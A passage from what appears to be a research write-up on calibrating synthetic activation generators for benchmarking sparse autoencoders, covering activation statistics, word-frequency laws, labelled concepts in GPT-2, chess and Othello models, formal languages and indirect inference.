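According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), the extreme values occur in a few fixed coordinates, on the first token of a text and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They seem hard to remove. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), researchers gave small models a separate, protected channel for their predictions, and the models formed the same kind of outlier inside it. A generator could imitate these outliers with a rare, very large feature along a single coordinate, but none of the five published generators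 includes one.

### What fourth moments add

Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. Researchers usually subtract 3, so that a normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0. For a feature with constant magnitude, the excess kurtosis is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 6,

which depends only on its frequency. It is about 95 for feature A and 20 for feature B. A researcher who could observe one feature alone could therefore read off its frequency without knowing its magnitude.

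This signal almost disappears when there are many more features than dimensions. Suppose N independent features of equal variance and excess kurtosis K have random directions in D dimensions. Along a random direction, the excess kurtosis is only about 3K/N. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves a similar reduction, of order 1/d, for densely mixing d coordinates. Even along a feature's exact direction, variance from the other features reduces the excess kurtosis to about K/(1 + N/D)². With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, an excess kurtosis of 95 falls to about 0.2, and one of 20 falls to about 0.04. A million samples could be enough to distinguish these values along a known direction, but the purpose of the SAE is to find that direction.

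*Sliding Networks* (2026) reports that, in a small experimental model, the first block's feedforward neurons have an excess kurtosis of 29 to 79 before their nonlinearity, compared with about −0.1 for the residual stream after that block. Kurtosis was computed across the coordinates of a single vector, so the high values show that a few neurons had far larger values than the rest, not how often any neuron is active across tokens. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fail a test for normality, although it also lists six that pass, which makes 33. Failing the test rules out a normal distribution but doesn't identify the actual one.

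*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) comes closer to what a generator needs. It uses independent component analysis (ICA), which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction and then searches for the directions along which their values are furthest from a normal distribution. In GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, activations were less normally distributed along SAE decoder directions than along random directions, and least normally distributed along ICA's directions.

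ICA leads partly because it selects directions for this property. The result for SAE directions is more surprising because SAEs aren't trained for this property, but it still depends on SAEs. ICA also assumes that activations are sums of independent components. It can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions, so it can't count features in superposition.

Clusters of activations can also produce high kurtosis. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models residual-stream activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with as many as 32,000 regions, each a normal distribution that varies mainly along ten directions. A narrow region that contains 1% of the tokens and lies 10 units from the rest produces the same variance and kurtosis as feature A along the line between the region and the other tokens. Several features can be active on one token, whereas the region model assigns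 each token to one region, but moments along a single direction don't reveal this difference.

### How often words occur

Text provides evidence about frequency without any use of activations. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014) uses the more general curve 1/(rank + β)^α, which Ayonrinde later fitted to SAE latents. For words, α is near 1 and β is near 2.7.

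Piantadosi warns that the usual way of plotting this law makes it look too regular. When word ranks and frequencies come from the same text, even equally common words produce a falling curve, because chance makes some of them more frequent in that sample. He avoids this by estimating ranks from one part of the text and frequencies from another. The same precaution applies to ranking SAE latents, especially rare ones.

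After this correction the law still fits closely, but the deviations aren't random, even among the 25 most common words. The exponent also varies with the kind of word. The frequency of number words falls with an exponent of about 2 as the number grows, and different parts of speech have different curves. Piantadosi suggests that the overall fit comes partly from combining these curves. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, report that the law holds for words over at most three to four orders of magnitude before the curve breaks.

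Similar curves appear under very different conditions. Piantadosi got one by treating the letter "e" instead of the space as the boundary between words. In another experiment, 25 people wrote stories about eight invented creatures with nothing to distinguish them, and used the creatures' names with nearly Zipfian frequencies. These results make it plausible that the features of a language model follow a similar curve. They also make such a curve poor evidence that a researcher has found the right features, since the wrong units can produce one too.

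### How often a model needs its skills

A power law for what networks learn can also be inferred from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction loss falls as the model grows. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn separate skills, or "quanta", starting with the most often used. They assume that each token requires one skill and that the k-th skill is useful with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1). Once a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

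Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size by the same exponent α. For the six smaller of the seven Pythia models tested, it was 0.083, which implies a frequency exponent of 1.083. (The largest model didn't fit the trend.)

Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the exponent more directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by which parameter changes would improve each prediction. They assumed that predicting tokens with similar gradients requires the same skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which the researchers considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. On artificial data with a true exponent of 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

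Neither estimate uses an SAE, but both depend on strong assumptions. Michaud and colleagues found that loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which suggests that most tokens use several skills. They also acknowledge that skills may depend on one another or may not be separate units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time, and that it predicts no benefit from increasing size when the frequency exponent is exactly 1.

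A scaling law may not require feature frequencies to follow a power law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that in toy models with strong superposition, loss fell almost as a power of the number of dimensions, whatever the feature frequencies were. Shi and colleagues explain that the average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, which by itself can make the loss fall as 1/m. The scaling of a language model's loss is therefore compatible with a power law of frequencies but doesn't establish one.

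### From words and skills to features

If every feature responded to exactly one word, features would have the same frequencies as words. But a feature can also respond to a group of words, and the grouping can greatly change the exponent. Suppose that word frequencies in a vocabulary of 50,257 are proportional to 1/rank, an exponent of 1, and that the first feature responds to the most common word, the second to words 2 and 3, the third to words 4 to 7, and so on, doubling each time. The features are then almost equally frequent, each firing on between 6% and 9% of tokens, except for the last, whose group is incomplete.

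Some features also respond to context rather than to single words. A "legal text" feature, for example, may fire throughout a contract, so its frequency depends on how many contracts are in the data. Liu and Han found that ICA components in early layers respond mostly to single tokens, while those in deeper layers depend on more context. Word frequencies are therefore probably a better guide to features in early layers than in deeper ones.

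Another difference is that token frequencies sum to 1, because each position in a text holds one token, while feature frequencies sum to L0, the average number of active features. With 16,384 features and an L0 of 34, frequencies proportional to 1/rank would require the first feature to fire on 330% of samples. Limiting the first feature to 40% while keeping an exponent of 1 requires a β of about 11. This constraint may partly explain why Ayonrinde found a higher β for latents (6.8) than for words (2.7).

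The cut-off at the rare end is even less certain. In the same 50,257-token vocabulary, SynthSAEBench's rarest listed feature, at one in 2,000, would be as common as the 175th most common token. Korznikov and colleagues' lower limit, about one in 316,000, would rank about 28,000th. The rarest token would occur once in about 570,000 tokens, or once in 3.3 million with the 256,000-token vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B. These last two frequencies depend on how many tokens the model's designers chose to include.

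Michaud and colleagues' theory suggests a different cut-off, based on how many examples a model needs to learn a skill. Pythia's training data contain about 300 billion tokens. If a skill takes 1,000 examples, the rarest one learned would be useful once in 300 million tokens. This gives about 6 million skills with an exponent of 1.083, or about 2 million with 1.24. But 1,000 is a guess, and requiring 10,000 would reduce the 6 million to about 0.8 million. The model may also have too few parameters to learn that many skills.

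*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the rarest SAE latents fire less often than a power law predicts. Ayonrinde attributed a similar drop to training, but rare words also fall below a simple power law, so the latents alone don't show whether the drop comes from training or from the text.

### The number of features and their correlations

The measurements rule out some simple generators. Equal features in random directions produce a spectrum that is too even, and features with similar magnitudes can't reproduce the outliers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A frequency law with a minimum of one in 2,000 is also hard to defend for early layers, where many components respond to single tokens, because nearly all tokens are rarer than that.

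Raw activations give only a lower bound on the number of features. A sum of N directions can't vary along more than N dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B varies noticeably along all 4,096 of its dimensions, so it needs at least 4,096 features, unless some of the variation is noise. There is no upper bound, because a feature can be split without changing the activations. For example, a feature that fires on 4% of tokens could be replaced by four with the same direction and magnitude, each firing on a different quarter of those tokens.

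Correlated features can produce the same covariance matrix as uncorrelated features with different directions. The parent and child in the earlier example of absorption have perpendicular directions and a correlation of +0.61. Their variances are 0.090 and 0.038, and their covariance is 0.036. Two uncorrelated features with directions (0.89, 0.46) and (−0.46, 0.89) and variances of 0.109 and 0.020 produce the same covariance matrix.

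In larger models, the variances and covariances of activations are far too few to determine the correlations between features. A 768-dimensional covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, while 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. The same space has nearly 15 billion distinct fourth moments, which is enough in principle, but the useful part of each is small because so many features share the space. ICA uses this kind of information, but it assumes that the components are independent, so it can't measure on its own how features depend on one another.

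## What do labelled concepts and models with known variables show about true features?

Researchers can calculate how often two concepts occur, and how correlated they are, from labels showing where each is present. People can label text, and in a board game or an artificial language, a researcher can compute the labels from the rules. These calculations don't use an SAE, so an SAE's mistakes can't affect them. But the researcher chooses which concepts to label, and the model may represent them differently or not at all.

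### Counting labels

Suppose annotators label 100,000 tokens, marking 20,000 as "animal" and 5,000 of those also as "dog". The frequencies are 20% and 5%, and the correlation between the labels is +0.46. An SAE whose "animal" latent misses every dog would give a correlation of −0.10.

Rare concepts require many labelled tokens. A count of 100 has a random error of about 10%. Reaching that precision for the rarest feature listed in SynthSAEBench, which occurs on one token in 2,000, would take 200,000 labelled tokens. For a feature at Korznikov and colleagues' lower limit, it would take about 32 million. Measuring how often two concepts occur together also takes many tokens, since two independent concepts that each occur on 1% of tokens coincide only 100 times in a million. Labels are therefore least useful for rare concepts, where published generators differ most.

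Correct labels can still give the wrong frequency for the model's feature. Annotators might mark all 100 tokens of a paragraph about dogs, while the model's "dog" feature fires on only ten of them. The label's frequency is then ten times too high. Datasets built for training classifiers often contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, in which case the share of positives doesn't show how often the concept occurs in ordinary text.

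People also label only the concepts they think of. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, a concept few annotators would think to label.

### From labels to directions and strengths

A generator also needs each feature's direction and magnitude. If a concept has direction d and mean magnitude m, and everything else in the activation is independent of it, then

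E[x | present] − E[x | absent] = m·d.

A researcher can find how much the magnitude varies by projecting every activation onto d. The projections vary only because of other features when the concept is absent, and also because of the concept's strength when it is present. For example, if the projections have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.0 without the concept, and mean 5.5 and standard deviation 1.4 with it, the mean magnitude is 5 and its standard deviation is √(1.4² − 1.0²) ≈ 0.98.

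This calculation is wrong when concepts occur together. In the earlier absorption example, the parent fires on 10% of samples and the child on 4%, always with the parent. Both have magnitude 1.

| | True feature | Difference of means | Regression on both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Child | (0, 1) | (0.94, 1) | (0, 1) |

The difference of means for the child contains nearly all of the parent. If the researcher has labelled both concepts, a linear regression that predicts the activations from the labels removes the mixture. Without a label for the parent, the child's vector is (0.94, 1), almost the same as the (1, 1) that the absorbing SAE learned, although the child's frequency would still be right.

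A supervised probe learns the direction that best separates samples with a concept from samples without it, which may not be the feature's own direction. Suppose an activation contains only "plural noun", along (1, 0), and "legal text", along (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "plural noun" can avoid all interference from "legal text" by using the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to it. The probe then detects plural nouns perfectly, but its cosine with their true direction is only 0.8. Probes are therefore useful for checking whether a model represents a concept, but they are a poor way to measure the direction a generator should use.

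A feature that is simply on or off can produce projections with one peak or two, depending on how common the feature is and how much other features interfere with it. Suppose the feature has constant magnitude and the interference is normally distributed. In SynthSAEBench, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.21 times the magnitude, and a feature that fires on 1% of samples produces a small second peak. At 0.29, the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 2B, that second peak disappears into the tail of the first, although a feature that fires on half of the samples would still produce two peaks. A smooth distribution is therefore weak evidence that a concept comes in degrees. Plotting labelled and unlabelled samples separately avoids this problem.

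### Probing with a few neurons or latents

Before SAEs became common, researchers used sparse probing to study neurons instead of latents. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built labelled datasets from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They examined how specific some "context neurons" are and collected many examples of early-layer neurons that respond to unrelated things.

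A Wikidata label records a fact about the world, such as a person's occupation. The model may not have learned that fact, or may not use it when processing the person's name.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) extends sparse probing to SAE latents and 113 datasets. Its detailed results list nine scores for each dataset. These range from 0.991 to 1 for one dataset and from 0.551 to 0.856 for another, which comes from the GLUE collection of language-understanding tasks. A clear label can be easy or hard to recover from activations, and how well the harder ones are recovered depends a great deal on the method.

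### Names in GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) takes its labels from earlier research on one computation in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers had already traced the attention heads responsible (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) and found that three facts about the prompt matter: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first.

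They model a head's activation as

a ≈ mean + u(recipient) + u(giver) + u(order).

Each u is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average. This works here because the three attributes vary almost independently. In an earlier version under the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) recommend regression when attributes are correlated.

The statistics follow from the design of the prompts, so they don't measure how often GPT-2 uses the features on ordinary text. Exactly three features are active on each prompt. The dataset has 216 names, so if all are equally likely, the feature for each name as recipient is active on about 0.5% of prompts, and the feature for each name order is active on half. Magnitudes can't be measured either, because Makelov and colleagues' model gives each feature a fixed strength. They consider that reasonable for names, which are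 either in a sentence or not.

If the features are correct, subtracting u(Mary) and adding u(Anna) should make the model behave as if the prompt had named Anna. In the 2024 version, editing the recipient or the order gave the same prediction as the real activation from the changed prompt more than 80% of the time. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the model uses the directions.

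They then gave SAEs the same task, letting them swap latents to imitate each edit. L1 SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised features. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised features, as did gated SAEs to a lesser degree. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The researchers had set the TopK SAEs to three active latents, the number in their own model. Nobody knows the right number for ordinary text, and the earlier experiments with a wrong L0 suggest that knowing it matters.

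SAEs trained on these prompts with their directions frozen at random values did much worse than ordinary ones. That fits poorly with Korznikov and colleagues' results, in which partly random SAEs made targeted edits about as well as trained ones. But in the 2024 version, the frozen SAEs did as well as ordinary L1 SAEs trained on general web text, so training on these prompts seems to have mattered as much as learning the directions.

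Two smaller experiments gave mixed results. In a task about which of two years is later, swapping two latents of an SAE trained on the task reproduced the right prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit. In a small model trained on children's stories, swapping up to eight latents of a general TopK SAE didn't match the effect of the supervised features.

#### What the SAEs missed

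One head in GPT-2 small represents both the giver's and the recipient's names in its queries, the vectors that help determine which earlier tokens it reads. Removing either name changes the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. The recipients' features are slightly longer than the givers'. Makelov and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with 1,024 to 8,192 latents and a wide range of penalties, and counted the names for which some latent had an F1 of at least 0.5. The best SAE had such a latent for 85% of the recipients' names, but no SAE had one for more than 10% of the givers' names.

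Rarity doesn't explain the difference, because the same names appear in both roles. When the researchers subtracted part of the recipients' features from the activations, the SAEs found more of the givers' names. A toy model with random directions and the same two average lengths showed a similar imbalance. A generator calibrated to these SAEs would therefore omit most of the givers' names, although they matter to the model about as much as the recipients'.

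The SAEs made the opposite mistake with word order, which has only two values. They often spread it over ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no evident meaning. A generator calibrated to these latents would replace a feature that fires on 50% of prompts with about ten much rarer ones. The split latents resembled one another across random seeds and training sets more than expected by chance, so retraining wouldn't have exposed the error. In a toy model with two clouds of points, a suitable random SAE with many latents even had a lower loss than an ideal one with two.

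Labels don't settle every ambiguity, however. Makelov and colleagues also tried a scheme with one feature for each combination of name and order, such as "Mary is the recipient and comes first". It reproduced the activations almost equally well:

| | Separate attributes | Combined attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 434 | 864 |
| Active features per prompt | 3 | 2 |
| Frequency of a name feature | 0.46% | 0.23% |

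They prefer the separate scheme because the combined features were roughly a name plus half of the order feature. Another natural scheme, which labelled the first, second and third name in the sentence, reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. Such tests can rule out bad labels, but several good ones with different statistics can remain.

### Chess and Othello

Game transcripts offer many more known variables. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) studied two small transformers that predict the next move, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that such models represent the state of the board.

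Replaying a game shows exactly what is on the board after each move. The researchers define 768 properties for chess, one for each combination of square, piece colour and piece type, and 128 for Othello. They add properties such as "the king is in check", which a program can also compute. Counting therefore gives the frequency of every property and the correlations between them, but not their magnitudes, because the rules of the game don't determine how strongly a network represents each property.

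Their first score, coverage, is the F1 of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over properties. The second, board reconstruction, measures how much of the board the latents that detect some property with a precision of at least 0.95 recover together.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
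| Best SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(A more detailed table in the same paper has lower chess scores for the SAEs, 0.41 and 0.67.)

The probes score higher than the SAEs, as they do on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data. The gap between the two SAE scores is more useful for calibration. Many latents fire on combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Together, these latents describe the board well, but each misses most of the positions in which its pawn or knight appears. If a latent has an F1 of 0.48 and a precision of 0.95, its recall is 0.32, and it fires about a third as often as the property it detects. A researcher who estimated feature frequencies from these latents would conclude that the model has many rare features instead of fewer common ones.

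SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures (sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from their reconstructions), but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction of the board.

The researchers also measured shrinkage by finding the factor that best rescales an SAE's reconstructions, where 1 means no shrinkage. The factor was about 0.98 in chess and 0.80 in Othello, so a magnitude correction estimated on one model can't be assumed to work for another.

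#### When a label isn't the model's variable

In both games, an obvious label can fail to match the feature the model uses. Researchers who labelled Othello discs "black" and "white" found that only a nonlinear probe could read the board well. When others relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours", a linear probe worked. The chess model also represents pieces as "mine" and "yours". One latent fires for a knight on e2 or e7, which can be read as a single feature, "the opponent's knight, one square in front of its back rank". This latent would seem imprecise if scored against the label "white knight on e2". Karvonen and colleagues avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White moves.

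Other properties may not be features of the model at all. The next table shows F1 scores in chess, with the same tests on a model whose weights are random:

| Property | Probe | Best latent | Probe, random weights | Best latent, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
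| Fork available | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The chess model seems to have learned to recognise check, since the random network can't. The high scores for queens and castling are much weaker evidence of learning, because a random network still passes on information about the moves and the length of the game, and these are good clues to whether a player has lost the queen or castled. Even the probes do badly on forks and pins, so the model may represent them nonlinearly or not at all. In either case, there would be no direction for an SAE to find, so failing to find one wouldn't be a fault in the SAE.

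A correlate can mislead researchers even when the variable is as simple as a piece on a square. Early in a game, most pieces are still where they started, so a token's position in the transcript almost determines the board. An SAE on the first layer scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board when the score included pieces on their starting squares, but only 0.01 when it excluded them.

#### How games differ from language

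The counts from games are exact, but they would be poor settings for a generator of language-model activations. An Othello game that fills the board goes from 5 discs after the first move to 64 after the last. On average, about 27% of the 128 properties are true at once, whereas the average feature in SynthSAEBench fires on 0.2% of samples. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that SAE latents in another Othello model, with 128 dimensions, were far denser than in language models and fired more often as the game went on. In some late feedforward blocks, almost as many latents were active as the model has dimensions.

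Games are more useful for showing what kinds of dependence a generator should be able to produce. In chess, the white king stands on one of 64 squares, so exactly one of the 64 features for its position is active at a time. "May castle kingside" and "may castle queenside" each imply "may castle", and both can be true at once. With its usual settings, SynthSAEBench allows at most one active child per parent, so it can't produce both castling features together.

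### Formal languages and known circuits

An artificial grammar lies between games and text. Suppose a noun phrase is an article and a noun 70% of the time, and an article, an adjective and a noun 30% of the time. A phrase then has 2.3 words on average, so 43% of words are articles, 43% are nouns and 13% are adjectives. No word is both a noun and an adjective, so at these frequencies the correlation between the two labels is −0.34. A researcher can compute all these values before training anything.

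Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained transformers on three formal languages: nested brackets of two types, arithmetic-like expressions, and sentences from a simplified English grammar. SAEs on these models often found interpretable latents, but the results depended heavily on how the SAEs were trained. Some latents that tracked a property of the input had no effect on the model's behavior. A latent can therefore match a known variable's frequency without being part of the model's computation.

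*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) uses the parts of speech in a formal language as its known concepts. It reports reconstruction error and dead latents for each part of speech, and measures correlations between the SAE's activations for different parts of speech. When the grammar is known, researchers can compare such correlations with their true values, which they can't do for a model trained on ordinary text.

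A model could represent some variables in a grammar with different sets of features. For example, we know exactly how many brackets are open at each point in a string of brackets, but the grammar doesn't determine how the model represents that number. The model could use one direction whose strength grows with the number, so a single feature would fire whenever any bracket is open. It could also use a separate on-off feature for each number, in which case each feature would fire less often and no two would fire together.

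Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by building the computation into the model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains a transformer to follow a known program. The training method swaps parts of the network's internal state between two inputs and requires the output to change as the program's output would if the corresponding variables were swapped. It also prevents parts of the network that aren't assigned to the program from affecting the output. One of the larger models performs the same recipient-naming task as GPT-2 small.

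In these models, a researcher can run the program on any inputs and obtain every variable's value, frequency and correlation with the others. The researcher also knows each component's causal role, which labels on text never provide. Gupta and colleagues use the models to evaluate methods for discovering circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. Their training determines which component holds a variable but leaves open whether the variable lies along a single direction inside it, which matters for an SAE test. The variables' frequencies would again reflect the program and its inputs, so they wouldn't show how often features occur in a general language model.

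### Do labels avoid the assumption of linear directions?

Counting how often a labelled concept occurs doesn't require assuming that features are directions. The frequency of "king in check" is the same whether the model represents it as a direction, as a curve or not at all. Any measurement that links the label to activations in the terms a generator uses, such as magnitude, does require that assumption, because a feature's magnitude has to be measured along a direction.

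Linear methods can miss a concept even when the activations fully determine whether it is present. Suppose a concept is present when the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and absent when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. The average activation is (0, 0) with and without the concept, so the difference of means is zero. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, gives every sample a 50% chance of containing the concept, although the product of the two coordinates is positive exactly when the concept is present. Belrose and colleagues proved a general result in 2023 that Makelov and colleagues apply to their averaged features. With unlimited data, these features are zero exactly when the best logistic regression probe is no better than a constant guess.

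A linear test on labelled data can therefore fail visibly, which is an advantage over an SAE. An SAE always returns some list of directions, whereas a probe's score of 0.67 on pins shows that something is missing, though not why. In Othello, a better label fixed the problem, but it is unknown whether one exists for forks and pins in chess.

A nonlinear probe can detect representations that linear methods miss, but its success is harder to interpret. A probe that is flexible enough could compute the board from the moves encoded in the activation, even if the model never did. Editing the activation and checking whether the model's next move changes accordingly would help to show whether the model computes the board or only the probe does.

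## How can a generator be calibrated without relying on the method it will test?

Raw activations, word counts and labels determine some of a generator's settings, but not most correlations, the hierarchy or the rare end of the frequency law. Korznikov and colleagues describe how to add correlations without arbitrary assumptions as an open question. A researcher can proceed without copying an SAE's statistics into the generator in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest: testing on many plausible generators, calibrating with a different method, holding back some measurements as a check, and using indirect inference to search for settings that make an SAE behave as it does on a language model.

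### Testing over a range of generators

Researchers who can't determine some settings can choose a range of values that seems plausible for each. They then build generators with settings from these ranges, train every SAE design on data from each generator, and claim only what holds across all the generators.

Korznikov and colleagues tried only two frequency laws, but those were enough to rule out the claim that TopK generally finds nearly all the features. It found nearly all of them under one law but fewer than half under the other. But it beat the other three designs under both laws and on SynthSAEBench, so the claim that it outperforms them still holds, at least for SAEs trained the way Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs.

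Chanin and Garriga-Alonso covered more settings but changed one group at a time. They tested strong correlations and widely spread magnitudes separately, so their results don't show what happens when a model has both. Trying every combination of seven settings with three values each would require 2,187 generators. Training five SAE designs on each would take about 3,600 hours on one GPU, at 20 minutes per SAE.

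Random draws from the ranges are cheaper. If a result holds on n randomly drawn generators, then with 95% confidence it fails on no more than a share

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of the range. This share is 14% for 20 generators and 5% for 60. Training five designs on 60 generators would take about 100 GPU hours.

A researcher can also look for failures on purpose. A commenter on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* suggested having a second Claude search for generator settings, within reasonable limits, that make the first Claude's SAE fail. This may be quicker than random sampling because a single failure refutes a general claim. But if the search finds no failures, it doesn't provide a figure like the 5% above.

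The ranges should include the SAE's own settings. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso halved all the firing frequencies, they also halved the SAEs' L0, from 25 to 12.5. Nobody can make that adjustment on a language model, where the true L0 is unknown, so a range test should include SAEs whose L0 is too low or too high. It also needs several runs per generator because, as Chanin concedes of his own variants, the results mix the effect of the generator with chance in the choice of tasks.

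This procedure avoids circularity only if the ranges don't come from SAEs, and it doesn't calibrate the generator. The true values may fall outside the ranges, and if the researcher widens the ranges to include them, few claims may hold across the wider ranges.

### Calibrating with one method and testing another

Suppose a researcher takes the generator's statistics from a method other than the one under test. The generator then contains the other method's mistakes, which the tested method may not share. This costs little more than fitting the second method once, but its value depends on the pair:

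| Calibrate with | Test | Errors that could still distort the test |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | TopK SAE | Both absorb parents into children and miss rare features |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | SAE | Both assume linear directions; ICA finds no correlations, and no more components than dimensions |
| Regions, as in *From Directions to Regions* | SAE | Each token belongs to one region, so no two features fire together |

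Calibrating the generator with an L1 SAE and testing a TopK SAE would fail on the parent and child features, because the TopK SAE would get a perfect score for reproducing the L1 SAE's absorption. Calibrating with ICA introduces a different error, because ICA can't represent the correlation between the two features.

The researcher can measure part of the circularity by calibrating and testing in both directions. Take these invented scores:

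| | Data calibrated with an SAE | Data calibrated with ICA |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's score | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| ICA's score | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Each method scores 0.15 higher on data made from its own statistics than on data made from the other's. A difference in difficulty can't explain this, because an easier dataset would raise both methods' scores. The gap therefore comes from testing each method on its own statistics, and the SAE's score of 0.80 on the other method's data is the fairer one to report. A gap of zero wouldn't rule out circularity for two SAE designs that both absorb features, because each would do equally well on data containing the other's mistakes.

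### Holding some measurements back

A researcher can also fit a generator to some measurements of a language model and check it against others, which they have to choose before they start. If they adjust the generator to remove a mismatch with a held-out measurement, that measurement has become part of the fit and they need a new one to check against.

SynthSAEBench shows how such a check can expose a problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fitted the length of the activations but not the average cosine between them, which is far lower than in an early layer of GPT-2. (A proper check would use layer 10 of Pythia-160m, the layer whose lengths they matched.)

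The held-out measurement must not follow from the fitted ones. For example, suppose the researcher fits a mean length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5. The mean squared length is then 28² + 5² = 809. The mean squared length also equals the total variance plus the squared length of the mean vector. If the researcher fits a total variance of 469 as well, the mean vector must have a squared length of 340. The average cosine is then about 340/809 = 0.42, so checking it would test only the arithmetic.

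Fourth moments and the language model's response to artificial activations are better checks on a generator fitted to means and covariances. Giglemiani and colleagues used the second check when they tested for plateaus in GPT-2, and their recombined latents failed the test.

Checks on raw activations take little compute because they don't require training an SAE. However, very different generators can pass them, and a failed check doesn't show which setting caused the failure.

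### Indirect inference

Economists often have a model they can simulate but can't fit directly. In a stochastic volatility model, for instance, the typical size of price changes varies at random, and nobody observes it. Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault (1993), in *Indirect Inference*, showed how to estimate such a model using a simpler one, called the auxiliary model, which may be wrong. The auxiliary model could be an autoregression, which predicts each value from earlier ones and takes almost no time to fit.

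The researcher fits the auxiliary model to the real data and records its estimates. They then simulate data from the complicated model with trial settings, fit the auxiliary model to those data in the same way, and adjust the settings until the two sets of estimates agree. This can work even if the auxiliary model is badly biased, because the bias affects both sets of estimates. In *ABC and Indirect Inference*, Drovandi (2018) describes the method as a correction for assuming the wrong model.

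To calibrate a generator, the researcher would use an SAE as the auxiliary model:

1. Train an SAE on a language model's activations and record its statistics.
2. Choose trial settings for the generator and produce synthetic activations.
3. Train a new SAE on them, with the same design, width, L0 and number of samples.
4. Compare its statistics with those from step 1.
5. Change the generator's settings to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

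In the earlier notation, θ₀ stands for the language model's true statistics and M(θ) for what an SAE reports when the true statistics are θ. A circular calibration sets θ equal to M(θ₀), as if the SAE were right. Indirect inference looks for a θ such that

M(θ) = M(θ₀).

#### A worked example

Take the earlier feature whose magnitude is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that it fires on 10% of tokens. An SAE with a firing threshold of 0.3 catches 70% of the firings, so it reports a frequency of 7% and a mean magnitude of 0.65. The researcher knows only these two numbers. They assume that the magnitude is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and start by copying the SAE's numbers into the generator:

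| Round | Generator's frequency | Generator's mean magnitude | SAE's frequency | SAE's mean magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.65 | 5.4% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.50 | 6.4% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.50 | 7% | 0.65 |

In round 1, the new SAE fires less often and more strongly than the original. The researcher multiplies the generator's frequency by 7/5.4 and lowers its mean magnitude by the excess of 0.15. One more correction to the frequency gives the true values, although the SAE was wrong in every round.

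The researcher recovers the firings that the SAE misses by assuming that the distribution of magnitudes continues down to zero. The SAE never responds to firings below 0.3, so its output can't confirm this assumption. A feature that fires on 7% of tokens with magnitudes between 0.3 and 1 would have produced the same two numbers, and the researcher's answer would then be wrong.

#### Choosing and weighting the statistics

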